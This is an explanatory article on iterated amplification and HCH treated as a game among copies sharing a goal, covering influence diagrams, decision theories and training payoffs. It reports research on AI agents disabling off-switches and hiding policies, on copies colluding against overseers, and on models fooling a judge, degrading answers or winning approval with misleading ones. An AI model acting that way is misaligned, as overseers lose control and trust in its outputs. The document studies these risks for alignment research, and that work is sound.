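# Iterated amplification and HCH as a game among copies that share a goal

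## What are iterated amplification, HCH and a common-interest game?

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training a machine-learning model to answer questions that no person could answer, or even check, without help. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines their replies into an answer. The model then trains on these answers, and the person repeats the process with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tried it on small algorithmic problems. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an endless tree of copies of one human, each able to consult further copies. It is the ideal that iterated amplification would reach with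 perfect training.

A tree like that resembles an organisation. Each copy chooses what to ask and what to answer, no copy sees the whole job, and all of them are supposed to help produce a good answer at the top. In a common-interest game, every player receives the same payoff. Game theorists have known for decades that players in such a game can get stuck in a poor combination of strategies even though their interests don't conflict. Whether the copies can get stuck in this way depends partly on whether they count as separate players.

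### HCH and its tree of copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defined HCH using an imaginary person named Hugh, who has access to a question-answering machine. Given any question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had access to that same machine. The definition refers to itself, as the acronym does, so Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano first published the idea in January 2016, presenting it as the best precise stand-in then available for a human's "enlightened judgment" while acknowledging that it had plenty of problems.

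*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, has a small example in which the top copy receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" One of many ways to split this is for the top copy to ask two subquestions, 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, and work out 1 × 5019 itself. The copy that receives "What is 300 × 5019?" asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. Another copy returns 250,950 for 50 × 5019. The top copy adds these to 5,019 and answers 1,761,669. The copy that worked out 300 × 5019 never saw the number 351 and did not know what its answer was for.

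Anyone can check the answer to a multiplication problem, but Christiano and colleagues had harder questions in mind, such as which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The top copy might ask other copies to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their total cost, and search for risks in each. The copy working on cost might ask others about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much disruption a shorter journey is worth, and there is no outside measure the top copy could use to check whether it got them right.

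Richard Kennaway, a commenter under paulfchristiano's post, asked where the tree stops, because if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then so must every simulated Hugh. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail, such as passing each question on unchanged, which creates an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. But Hugh gets answers back if he answers what he can and passes down only simpler pieces of what he can't. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask about each lemma separately. The copy that receives the first lemma splits it again, and somewhere below, a copy gets a statement that it can prove. If a question leads back to itself, however, HCH may have more than one consistent set of answers.

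### Weak HCH, strong HCH and budgets

In weak HCH, the original definition, a copy asks a question, receives an answer, and the exchange ends. Strong HCH lets the conversation continue. In Ought's description of the mechanism, a copy that sends a message receives a reply and a pointer, which is a short label for the state in which the exchange left the other copy. The asker can use the pointer to send a follow-up, or include it in a message to a third copy, which can then question the same copy. Pointers can also stand for data, so a copy can pass on a whole book without reading it. Without pointers, a tree of people with limited time could not sort a list of a million elements, because nobody could take in the question. Later writers often say just "HCH" when they mean the strong version, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.

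The distinction between weak and strong HCH matters for modelling. A copy in weak HCH acts on one question and what its own helpers tell it, while a copy in strong HCH may act on a long history of messages. In strong HCH, two copies may also hold pointers to the same third copy, so the copies may form a network rather than a tree.

Nobody can run an infinite tree of either kind, so practical versions set limits. Ought gives each worker 15 minutes and caps the total number of calls, and HCH is the case with no cap. Every copy has a budget and decides how much of it a helper may use on a subquestion. Whatever the helper uses is subtracted from the copy's budget. The ideal doesn't include this decision because an infinite tree has no budget to divide.

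A commenter named cousin_it asked Christiano about a limited tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can make ten queries. Such a tree would contain just over 1.1 billion copies and do some three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that, with pointers allowed, this was roughly enough to start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to get fluent in calculus. The exchange doesn't settle how much such a tree could do, which depends on whether long chains of insight can be broken into day-sized pieces.

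### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification is meant to provide the benefit of such a tree without building more than one level at a time. Christiano and colleagues describe a loop involving the human, H, and the model, X, that runs roughly as follows.

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H writes an answer to the original question.
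2. The system records the question, the subquestions, the replies and H's final answer.
3. X trains by supervised learning to produce the final answer directly from the question, without the exchanges in between.
4. H takes the next questions with the new X as helper, and the cycle repeats.

To save human time, the designers also train a second model to imitate H's part (choosing subquestions and combining replies), and this model generates most of the training data. All these processes run in parallel.

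At first X answers at random, so H gets nothing useful from it. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on easy questions, H can then answer slightly harder ones, and X learns to copy those answers too. H and several copies of X together stay a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps learning from their answers.

The 2018 experiments used five toy tasks, with a hard-coded algorithm in the human's place. One task was to find where an element ends up after many applications of the same shuffle. To find the position after $2k$ applications, the algorithm asked for the position after $k$, then asked the same question about the result. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while supervised learning needed tens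 of millions of solved examples. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable when there is a known way to split the problem, but, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, it is no evidence that people can split messy real questions this way.

The link to HCH is easiest to see in the notation of Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Write $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for the human answering a question with access to a model $M$. Training pushes $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Suppose that each round of imitation is perfect and that the first model is useless. After one round the model answers as the human would alone. After two rounds it answers as a human who can consult such humans, and after $n$ rounds it matches a tree $n$ levels deep. If the process settles down, then

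$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M),$$

which means that the model answers every question exactly as the human would with access to the model. That is the definition of HCH. Hubinger notes what this limit would take: unlimited training data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

A real trained model falls short of the limit and may work differently inside. Splitting questions into subquestions serves only to produce training data. Once X has learned to answer in one go, it may use shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, and the network need not contain a tree of subquestions. "Copy" can therefore mean either one run of a simulated human in HCH or one run of the current model in the training loop. In both cases, each copy has its own input and no direct access to the others' inputs.

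### Influence diagrams

Researchers use influence diagrams to specify who decides what, and on what information. These diagrams start from a causal graph, in which nodes stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node is a decision, a utility (a quantity that a decision-maker tries to maximize), or a chance node, whose value follows fixed probabilities given its causes.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The person's physical activity and the step count on their fitness tracker are chance nodes, with an arrow from activity to step count. The recommended calorie intake is the decision node. Fitness is the utility node, with arrows from both physical activity and calorie intake. An information link, usually drawn as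 a dotted arrow, runs from the step count to the decision and means that the system can base its recommendation on the step count. Physical activity has no such link, so the system has to infer it.

A full model gives probabilities for every node except the decision. A decision rule supplies the missing probabilities, with a distribution over recommendations for each step count the system might observe. A good decision rule makes expected fitness high.

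With several decision-makers, the diagram also has to show which agent owns each decision node and each utility node. An agent's policy is the set of decision rules for all the decision nodes it owns. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university and a hiring algorithm that decides whether to offer the worker a job. The worker's temperament, hard-working or lazy, is a chance node with an information link to the worker's decision but not to the algorithm's, so the algorithm has to guess temperament from whether the worker has a degree. Anyone who draws such a diagram has to settle who owns each decision before asking what the best policy is. Ownership is obvious in the hiring problem but not in a tree of copies.

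### Common-interest games

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a strategy profile lists one strategy per player. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff as each other for any combination of actions, so a single function $u$ gives everyone's payoff. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the others. The team optimum is the profile with the highest common payoff.

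In the earlier transit question, the top copy asks one helper what the first design costs and another what the second design costs, then subtracts one figure from the other. Each helper can state the cost in today's prices or in the prices it expects when the money is spent, and neither sees the other's answer. Using made-up values, suppose two figures in today's prices give a clear comparison, worth 2, and two figures in future prices give a less clear one, worth 1. With one figure of each kind, the difference is meaningless and worth 0.

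| | Second helper: today's prices | Second helper: future prices |
|---|---|---|
| **First helper: today's prices** | 2 | 0 |
| **First helper: future prices** | 0 | 1 |

The team optimum is for both helpers to use today's prices. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since a helper who switched alone would lower the payoff from 2 to 0. In every common-interest game, a team optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Let $s^*$ be a team optimum, and suppose one player changes strategy while the others keep theirs. The result is another strategy profile, and by definition no profile has a payoff above $u(s^*)$. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so $s^*$ is an equilibrium. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) call this point obvious and credit it to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in 1972.

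The converse is false. If both helpers use future prices, a helper who switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Each is therefore doing the best it can given the other's choice, so the pair is in equilibrium at half the payoff they could have had. Only a joint switch would help, and Nash equilibrium is defined only by switches that one player makes alone. An equilibrium below the team optimum is called a bad equilibrium. An even worse equilibrium, not shown in the table, has each helper pick today's prices with probability one third, for an expected payoff of two thirds.

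Randomness can also produce a bad equilibrium when the players need to do different things. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both go for the same group. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.5, and neither taxi can raise it alone because every choice yields 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin.

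With two players and two actions each, anyone can find the optimum by reading the payoff table. But the table doubles in size with each additional two-action player. Thirty helpers with two options each give more than a billion cells, and a copy actually chooses among all the answers it could write. Any practical training method therefore searches locally, improving on whatever pattern it already has, and local search isn't guaranteed in general to reach the team optimum.

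### One policy, different information

The price example treated the two helpers as separate players, but it is unclear whether copies are separate players. Both helpers run on the same policy, whether that policy is a simulated human or a set of network weights. They can still behave differently because, as Emmons and colleagues observe, the action a shared strategy produces depends on the situation. The copy that receives "300 × 5019" and the copy that receives "50 × 5019" give different answers while following the same rule.

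Whoever draws the diagram can choose which models to treat as agents. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew iterated amplification with the model in training as the only agent, and left the earlier models that answer its subquestions in the background. They acknowledged that those models could also be treated as agents, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. That seems reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare many safety proposals, but less clearly so for studying whether the copies can settle on a bad pattern among themselves.

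The copies share one policy, like a single agent that makes many decisions, but each copy has only some of the information. An agent usually carries what it has learned from one decision to the next, while the copy that multiplied by 300 never received the number 351. In that respect the copies are more like a team whose members know different things. But a team member can change its own strategy while the others keep theirs, and retraining one copy of a model means retraining them all.

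## Should a tree of copies be drawn as one agent or as many decision nodes?

The 2019 diagram whose only agent is the model in training shows one round of iterated amplification. A hard question, $Q$, leads to several simpler questions, $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and so on, which an existing system, $X_k$, answers with $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on. The user combines these answers into a guess at the answer to $Q$, written $\hat{A}$. The questions, the answers from $X_k$ and the user's guess are all chance nodes. The only decision is the answer that a stronger system, $X_{k+1}$, gives after seeing $Q$. Its reward is high when that answer agrees with $\hat{A}$. Because its answer has no effect on $\hat{A}$, $X_{k+1}$ can do well only by predicting the user's guess.

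The researchers who made the diagram could have drawn $X_k$ as a second agent, but they decided against it partly because they regarded running an earlier system as an implementation detail. Within one round they were right. The weights of $X_k$ don't change while $X_{k+1}$ learns from its output, so $A_1$ follows from $Q_1$ by a fixed probability distribution, which a chance node can represent. The simplification loses nothing for a reader who only wants to know what $X_{k+1}$ is aiming at.

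The reason for drawing helpers as chance nodes gets weaker over several rounds, because $X_{k+1}$ becomes the next helper and its decision rule becomes the next round's fixed distribution. In the loop that Christiano and colleagues built, the processes run in parallel, so the helper keeps changing. Suppose the two helpers who price the transit designs have both settled on future prices. If they are chance nodes, their choice of prices is a fact about the environment that nobody in the diagram can change, so the diagram cannot represent the pair doing better by switching together.

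*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) works through at least one similar case in which leaving out an agent caused a mistake. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the reward, and the critic learns to match its predictions to that reward. Christiano had pointed out privately that one could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent. But that drawing implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, and it plainly does try to get reward. The mistake came from showing the actor and critic separately without treating the actor's choice as a decision. One can fix the drawing either by making the actor an agent too, or by leaving out the predictions and drawing a single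 agent whose action affects the state.

The amplification diagram also shows the helpers' answers without representing them as decisions. This avoids the actor-critic mistake as long as the helpers stay frozen, because frozen helpers don't adapt. To study how helpers come to use one set of prices rather than another, we have to represent their answers as decisions and assign each decision to an agent.

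### Four drawings of one small tree

In a two-level tree, the top copy receives $Q$ and sends subquestions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ to two helpers, who answer $A_1$ and $A_2$. The top copy reads both answers and gives a final answer, $A_0$. We assume for simplicity that $Q$ determines the subquestions, and that all three copies aim at the same utility, $U$, which measures how good $A_0$ is. The top copy has a decision rule $\pi_0(a_0 \mid q, a_1, a_2)$, and the helpers have rules $\pi_1(a_1 \mid q_1)$ and $\pi_2(a_2 \mid q_2)$. Together these determine the expected utility, $EU(\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2)$.

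There are at least four ways to draw this tree. Each has a precedent in work on other systems, but apparently nobody has compared them for amplification. They all use the same function $EU$, but they differ in which of its arguments may vary when someone asks whether the first helper is answering well.

| Drawing | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy:** one decision selects every rule | $\pi_0$, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ together | Only the chance nodes |
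| **One agent:** three decision nodes, one owner | $\pi_1$ alone, or all three if the agent reconsiders its policy | $\pi_0$ and $\pi_2$, or only the chance nodes |
| **Team:** three agents, one node each, common utility | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_0$ and $\pi_2$ |
| **Shared rule:** one rule governs both helpers | The rule, and so both helpers | $\pi_0$ |

Everitt, Carey and colleagues used the whole-policy drawing in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* for agents whose actions a user may override. Such an agent doesn't fully control its actions, so they drew its policy as the decision and its actions as consequences. For one learning algorithm, empirical SARSA, they added a second policy node to show that it optimises actions separately rather than jointly. They predicted that agents trained with methods that score whole policies, such as evolutionary strategies, would try to disable their off-switch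 and hide their policy, while agents trained with empirical SARSA would try only to disable the off-switch. Experiments in small simulated worlds confirmed these predictions, which is decent evidence that the choice between joint and separate optimisation can matter in practice. A tree of copies fits the whole-policy drawing if its designers search over complete sets of weights and score only the final answer.

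In the one-agent drawing, the agent's policy is the whole set of rules, so if the agent can set each rule freely, its best policy is the same as in the whole-policy drawing. The extra nodes show where information is missing, such as where no link runs from $A_1$ to $A_2$. They also let us check the policy one rule at a time, though a policy can pass that check and still be poor overall. For example, if both helpers use future prices, neither $\pi_1$ nor $\pi_2$ is worth changing alone, but a single owner can change both. The team drawing has the same nodes and arrows but assigns the decisions to different players, so changing both rules no longer counts as one player's move.

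*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) lets two decisions share a rule only if they have the same possible actions and the same possible observations. The two helpers meet this condition, since each reads a question and writes an answer. The top copy also reads two replies, so in this drawing it needs its own rule. Separate rules suit the training loop, where the helpers run on the model and a person (or another model imitating the person) is at the top. In HCH the same human fills every position, so one rule should cover the whole tree. It can if each copy's observation is a transcript containing its question and any replies so far, with no replies for a helper that consulted nobody.

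We can also evaluate a shared rule by letting one copy change its action while holding fixed what the rule does everywhere else. Game theorists have long argued over the two methods in a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. For a trained model, the methods correspond to different experiments. Retraining changes the rule, while editing one helper's reply during one run changes only that action.

### Mechanised graphs and two kinds of forgetting

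A mechanised graph shows whether two decisions share a rule, which an ordinary influence diagram doesn't. It gives each variable in the ordinary diagram an extra parent, called its mechanism, which represents the probability distribution that governs the variable. The mechanism of a decision $D$ is its decision rule, $\Pi_D$. An arrow from a mechanism to an ordinary variable represents one independent draw from that distribution.

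Arrows can also run between mechanisms. An arrow into $\Pi_D$ means that the best rule for $D$ may depend on the mechanism at the arrow's tail. In one example from Fox and colleagues, an autonomous taxi chooses whether to offer a passenger, Alice, a discount, and she sees the price before accepting or refusing. The taxi's best rule depends on how Alice responds to prices, so an arrow runs from Alice's rule to the taxi's. No arrow runs back, because once Alice has seen the price, her best choice doesn't depend on how the taxi set it.

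The two transit helpers are different because neither sees the other's answer. The first helper's best choice of prices depends on what the second does, and vice versa, so arrows run both ways between their rules and form a loop. If one agent owns both decisions, it lacks "sufficient recall", which requires that an agent's own rules contain no loop. If two agents own one decision each, both have sufficient recall, and the loop is a coordination problem between them.

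Mechanised graphs also separate two kinds of imperfect memory. An agent is forgetful if it doesn't know what it observed or chose at an earlier decision, and absent-minded if it can't tell whether it has already made the decision. Fox and colleagues illustrate both with versions of matching pennies, a game where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In the first version, Bob submits a move in advance and confirms it on the day, and he loses automatically if the two moves differ. He is forgetful, so on the day he can't remember which move he submitted. In the second version, the coins start heads up and Bob decides whether to turn his over. He is absent-minded, so when he sees heads he doesn't know whether he has already decided to leave the coin alone, and he decides again.

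Forgetful Bob and absent-minded Bob have the same ordinary diagram, with two decisions, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and no link from $B_1$ to $B_2$. In the mechanised graph, forgetful Bob has two rule nodes, each with an arrow to one decision, while absent-minded Bob has a single rule node with an arrow to each decision. Absent-minded Bob can't plan to do one thing the first time and another the second, because he can't tell the two occasions apart.

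A tree of copies can look like either the forgetful Bob or the absent-minded Bob. If one agent owns the helpers' decisions and can set $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ separately, it is forgetful, because it can't use at $Q_2$ what it saw at $Q_1$. If one rule governs both helpers, the agent counts as absent-minded. Absent-mindedness is common in machine learning. For example, a reinforcement learner whose policy maps the current state to an action, with no memory and no clock, is absent-minded because it uses the same rule for every decision.

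Fox and colleagues apply the same two ideas to teams whose members have a common goal but limited communication. A member who doesn't know what a teammate saw or did is in the position of a forgetful agent, and one who doesn't know whether a teammate has acted at all is in the position of an absent-minded one. A team with a common goal can therefore have the same graph as a single agent with imperfect memory, so calling the copies a team doesn't rule out drawing them as one agent.

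The graph also shows whether the copies share a source of randomness. If each copy samples its answer independently, every decision has its own source of chance. If the top copy puts the same random number into both subquestions, the helpers can use it to make matching choices that vary from one run to the next. A mechanised graph represents this with an extra node that all the affected decisions can observe. Leaving that node out assumes that the copies share no randomness, which is reasonable for separate runs of a model, but a prompt designer could easily make it false.

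### When a shared rule restricts the copies

The graph counts copies as absent-minded whenever one rule governs several of them, but in many cases the sharing has no effect. Suppose the first helper always receives a question $x_1$ and the second always receives a different question $x_2$. Take any two separate rules, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A single rule $\pi$ can reproduce both by setting

$$\pi(a \mid x_1) = \pi_1(a \mid x_1), \qquad \pi(a \mid x_2) = \pi_2(a \mid x_2).$$

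If a rule can be any table of questions and answers, two copies that share one rule can still produce every combination of behaviour that two separate helpers could. For example, under a single rule, the copy that prices the first transit design could use today's prices and the copy that prices the second could use future prices, though that would be a silly rule.

If both helpers receive the same question $x$, the shared rule gives them the same distribution over answers. The probability that the first answers $a$ and the second answers $b$ is $\pi(a \mid x)\,\pi(b \mid x)$, so their answers can differ only through random sampling. This is often harmless, since two copies that receive a question like "What is 300 × 5019?" should both answer 1,505,700.

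It does some harm when the top copy wants variety. Suppose it asks three helpers to name one risk in a transit design, using the same words each time, and the design has four equally serious risks. Three separate rules could cover three different risks every time. A shared rule does best by choosing among the four at random, and the expected number of different risks it finds is

$$4\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3\right) \approx 2.3.$$

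The remedy is cheap. If the top copy tells the helpers which of the three they are, their inputs differ and the restriction disappears.

A limited model can bring it back, because a network with a fixed number of weights can't store a separate choice for every possible question and has to treat many questions alike. In the extreme case, a model might have only one tendency, $w$, the probability of using today's prices in any question about cost. The copies pricing the two designs then have to share $w$ even though their questions differ, and training on one question changes the answers to both. Real networks fall somewhere between this and the unlimited table. The limit may help by discouraging the helpers from using different prices, but it can do harm when two similar questions need different treatment.

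Hugh has a version of the same problem. He can answer each question on its merits, and the definition of HCH doesn't require him to use the same prices each time. But every copy of Hugh has the same habits, so if he decides before the simulation starts that he will state all costs in today's prices, he changes the behaviour of every copy. A copy that first thinks of the idea during the run changes only its own answer, unless the others think of it too.

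### Is there a test for who is an agent?

Kenton and colleagues propose a test for agents that might tell the modeller which drawing is right. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three, with cheese on the right-hand square 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not adjust when the pipe gets wider.

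The full procedure works on mechanised graphs. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which rules respond. Further experiments separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. For example, the mouse normally cares how slippery the ice is, but it stops caring once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which shows that position was only a means. The procedure labels variables as decisions if their rules respond to these changes, and as utilities if an agent cares about them for their own sake. It then assigns decisions connected to the same utility to the same agent.

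A frozen copy of a model usually fails this test. If the top copy starts combining cost figures in a new way, the helper keeps answering as before, just as a thermostat wouldn't change its behaviour if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The training process may well pass, because retraining could produce a different helper. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent and the policy it produces generally doesn't. This favours placing the decision at the level being trained, either the shared rule or the whole policy. But whether retraining would respond to the quality of the top answer depends on what each copy's training rewards.

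Each copy of Hugh in HCH, however, is an agent by this standard, since humans usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have different consequences. A simulated Hugh who reads that his figure will go next to one in future prices can convert it without retraining. A capable language model can often do the same when its prompt explains how another copy will use the answer, so it is probably closer to Hugh than to a thermostat. The verdict therefore depends on what the copy can learn from its input as well as on what kind of system it is.

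The test also has trouble with agents that share a payoff. Kenton and colleagues tried it on an assistance game, in which a human knows their own preferences and a robot has to infer them from what the human does. The human and the robot share a utility and make two decisions each, and the test assigned all four decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error. Their proof that the test works excludes such games, and they hope later work can separate agents with a shared utility. If the test assigned a whole tree of copies to one agent, that would be very weak evidence that the tree is one agent, because the test also treats a human and a robot as one.

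They suggest that sufficient recall might help distinguish such agents. For the transit helpers, this would mean splitting the decisions between two agents, because the loop between the helpers' rules gives a single owner insufficient recall. But then Bob, who forgot which move he submitted, might also have to be split into two agents. That may be a convenient way to model Bob, but it doesn't seem to show that he is two people.

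Whether a variable counts as a decision also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model leaves out a utility but includes the variables that feed into it, the procedure labels those variables as utilities instead. For example, if the model leaves out the quality of the top answer and includes only the helpers' answers and an intermediate score, the score will look like the goal. The test can detect a bad drawing once the variables are in place, but the modeller still chooses the variables and, when the copies share a payoff, the number of agents.

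### What one copy's choice implies about the others

A copy thinking about its own choice knows that other copies run on the same rule, so it must also decide whether to hold their behaviour fixed while it considers changing its own. Decision theorists disagree about this. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the main positions using a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

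Here $D$ is the agent's decision, $\Pi_D$ is its decision rule and $O$ is what it has observed. The three main theories calculate the value of a choice as follows.

- Causal decision theory uses $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D = d), O]$. The $\mathrm{do}$ means setting the action from outside, which tells the agent nothing about its twin. The twin's behaviour stays fixed, so the agent defects.
- Evidential decision theory uses $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D = d, O]$. The action counts as evidence about the twin, so cooperating makes the twin's cooperation more likely and the agent cooperates.
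- Functional decision theory uses $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\Pi_D = \pi)]$, and treats a change to the rule as a change to what the source code does wherever it runs. The twin's behaviour changes too, so the agent cooperates.

MacDermott and colleagues also consider a causal decision theorist who chooses a rule instead of an action, and this agent still defects. On an ordinary physical reading of the graph, changing one agent's rule doesn't change the other's, even though both rules come from the same source code. Functional decision theory needs a different reading of "cause". *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) says that a causal agent intervenes on a physical fact about how its body behaves, while a functional agent intervenes on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves.

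The same calculations apply to the transit helpers, even though the twins have conflicting payoffs. Suppose the copies have settled on future prices, and the first helper considers using today's. Let $p$ be its probability that the second helper uses today's prices. For a causal decision theorist, using today's prices has an expected value of $2p$ and using future prices has an expected value of $1 - p$, so it switches only if $p$ is above one third. Because the copies have settled on future prices, $p$ is close to zero and the helper keeps using them. An evidential decision theorist expects the other copy to make the same choice, so it compares roughly 2 with roughly 1 and switches, as does a functional decision theorist. This reasoning relies on the copies treating their two questions alike, and the evidence gets weaker as the questions become less similar.

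This drawing treats the other copy as part of the environment rather than as a second agent, because MacDermott and colleagues restrict their models to a single decision and take the point of view of whoever is making it. The copy is much like the helpers in the 2019 amplification diagram, except that its choice can change when the agent's does. A bad equilibrium that would trap a team of causal decision theorists may therefore not trap copies that reason in one of the other ways. This helps in a tree with a common payoff, but it could be a problem for proposals that use several AI systems to police one another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems that reason this way might collude against their overseers.

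They also admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent using functional decision theory could find out by experiment what would happen if its source code produced a different rule everywhere. A designer who retrains a model doesn't have this problem, because new weights are a physical change that reaches every copy running on them, and the designer can run the tree again and look at the answers.

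## Do the copies really have the same payoff?

In the two-level tree, all three copies aimed at the same utility, $U$, which was the quality of the final answer. Whether that holds in a real system depends on how its designers train it. They can reward a copy for imitating a better answer to its own question, for winning an overseer's approval, or for the quality of the final answer. A copy's payoff here means the score that training increases, though a trained model may pursue something else.

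An amplified answer is what the human would write after consulting copies of the current model. Let $\hat{A}_0$ be the amplified answer to the original question, $Q$, and let $\hat{A}_1$ be the amplified answer to $Q_1$. The function $m$ measures how closely two answers match, and $J$ is the overseer's rating of an answer.

| Training signal | Payoff of the copy answering $Q_1$ | Payoff of the copy answering $Q$ |
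|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | $m(A_1, \hat{A}_1)$ | $m(A_0, \hat{A}_0)$ |
| **Approval** | $J(Q_1, A_1)$ | $J(Q, A_0)$ |
| **Outcome** | $U(A_0)$ | $U(A_0)$ |

In a common-interest game, the two payoffs in each row would be equal for every combination of answers. Only outcome reward guarantees this. Under imitation or approval, the first helper's payoff doesn't depend on $A_0$, so the helper can score well even when the final answer is poor.

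Outcome reward needs a way to score the final answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks that have no such score. Designers could instead ask a judge to rate the final answer and give every copy that rating as its reward. The copies would still be playing a common-interest game, but they would all gain from an answer that fooled the judge.

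### When imitation comes close to a common payoff

Within one round of imitation, the targets are fixed and each copy's payoff depends only on its own answer. The designers could instead give every copy the total, $m(A_0, \hat{A}_0) + m(A_1, \hat{A}_1) + m(A_2, \hat{A}_2)$, and each copy's best response would stay the same, because its answer doesn't affect the other copies' scores. Imitation with fixed targets is therefore equivalent to a common-interest game in which the common payoff is total accuracy and no copy needs to take the others into account.

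High total accuracy produces a good final answer if the human's own answers to the subquestions fit together, as they do in multiplication. But suppose the human tends to give the first transit design's cost in today's prices and the second's in future prices. Two helpers that copy the human perfectly get the highest possible accuracy score, but the difference between their figures doesn't measure how much more one design costs than the other.

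Christiano and colleagues thought the copies had an advantage over human organisations because each is trained only to solve the problem in front of it, which leaves no politics or conflicting preferences to manage. They were right that no copy gains by undermining another, but a copy also gains nothing by making its answer fit another's, so coordination depends on the habits of the human they imitate.

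A copy also gets no score for answering a subquestion while it is helping the human, so the model learns to answer $Q_1$ well only if $Q_1$, or something like it, comes up separately as a training question. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted the training questions to cover all the subquestions that might arise. They noted that the mix of questions also affects how the model divides its limited capacity, so its answers to rare kinds of questions can be less accurate.

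### Why an imitator might give less useful answers

The targets change over several rounds. The human reads $A_1$ and $A_2$ before writing $\hat{A}_0$, so a helper's answer affects the target that another copy must match. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't reward a model for this influence, and a myopic model, which optimizes only its score on the current question, would ignore it. Hubinger points out that a non-myopic model might give simpler, less useful answers to make the human consulting it easier to predict.

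Some made-up numbers show how this could be advantageous. Suppose a payoff is the probability of matching the target, and the first helper can either give a full account of a design's costs or say vaguely that they seem reasonable.

| First helper's answer | Matches its own target | Later copy matches the human's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full account** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| **Vague answer** | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

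When the human reads a full account, they weigh many details and their verdict is hard to predict. When the account is vague, they nearly always write that neither design is clearly better. A myopic model gives the full account because 0.90 is higher than 0.60. A model that optimizes both scores gives the vague one, and a designer who watched only prediction accuracy would think that training was going well.

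In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a moving average of the model's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data as the helper, rather than the newest version of the model, because early tests suggested that this made training more stable. The averaging also delays the effect of a change in the model's answers on the targets. That delay wouldn't remove the incentive for a model that cares about later batches.

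### An answer that wins approval and does harm

Approval-based amplification, as Hubinger describes it, trains a model to maximise the approval of a human who can consult the model. In the limit, this generally leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models, rather than to HCH. Each model maximises the approval of the part of the tree below it, so copies at different levels have different judges. Hubinger worries that such models could produce ideas that sound convincing but are bad.

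Suppose the top copy wants the cheaper of two transit designs. The first will cost $400 million if the ground is firm, which is 60% likely, and $700 million otherwise. The second will cost $500 million. The helper pricing the first design can answer "$400 million" with a neat breakdown, or give both figures and their probabilities. An overseer who likes clear answers rates the single figure 9 out of 10 and the pair 6.

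If the top copy reads the single figure, it recommends the first design, whose expected cost in millions of dollars is

$$0.6 \times 400 + 0.4 \times 700 = 520.$$

If it reads both figures, it can do this sum itself and recommend the second design at $500 million. The answer with the higher approval leads it to recommend a design that costs $20 million more on average. A reward based on outcomes would favour the answer that gives both figures.

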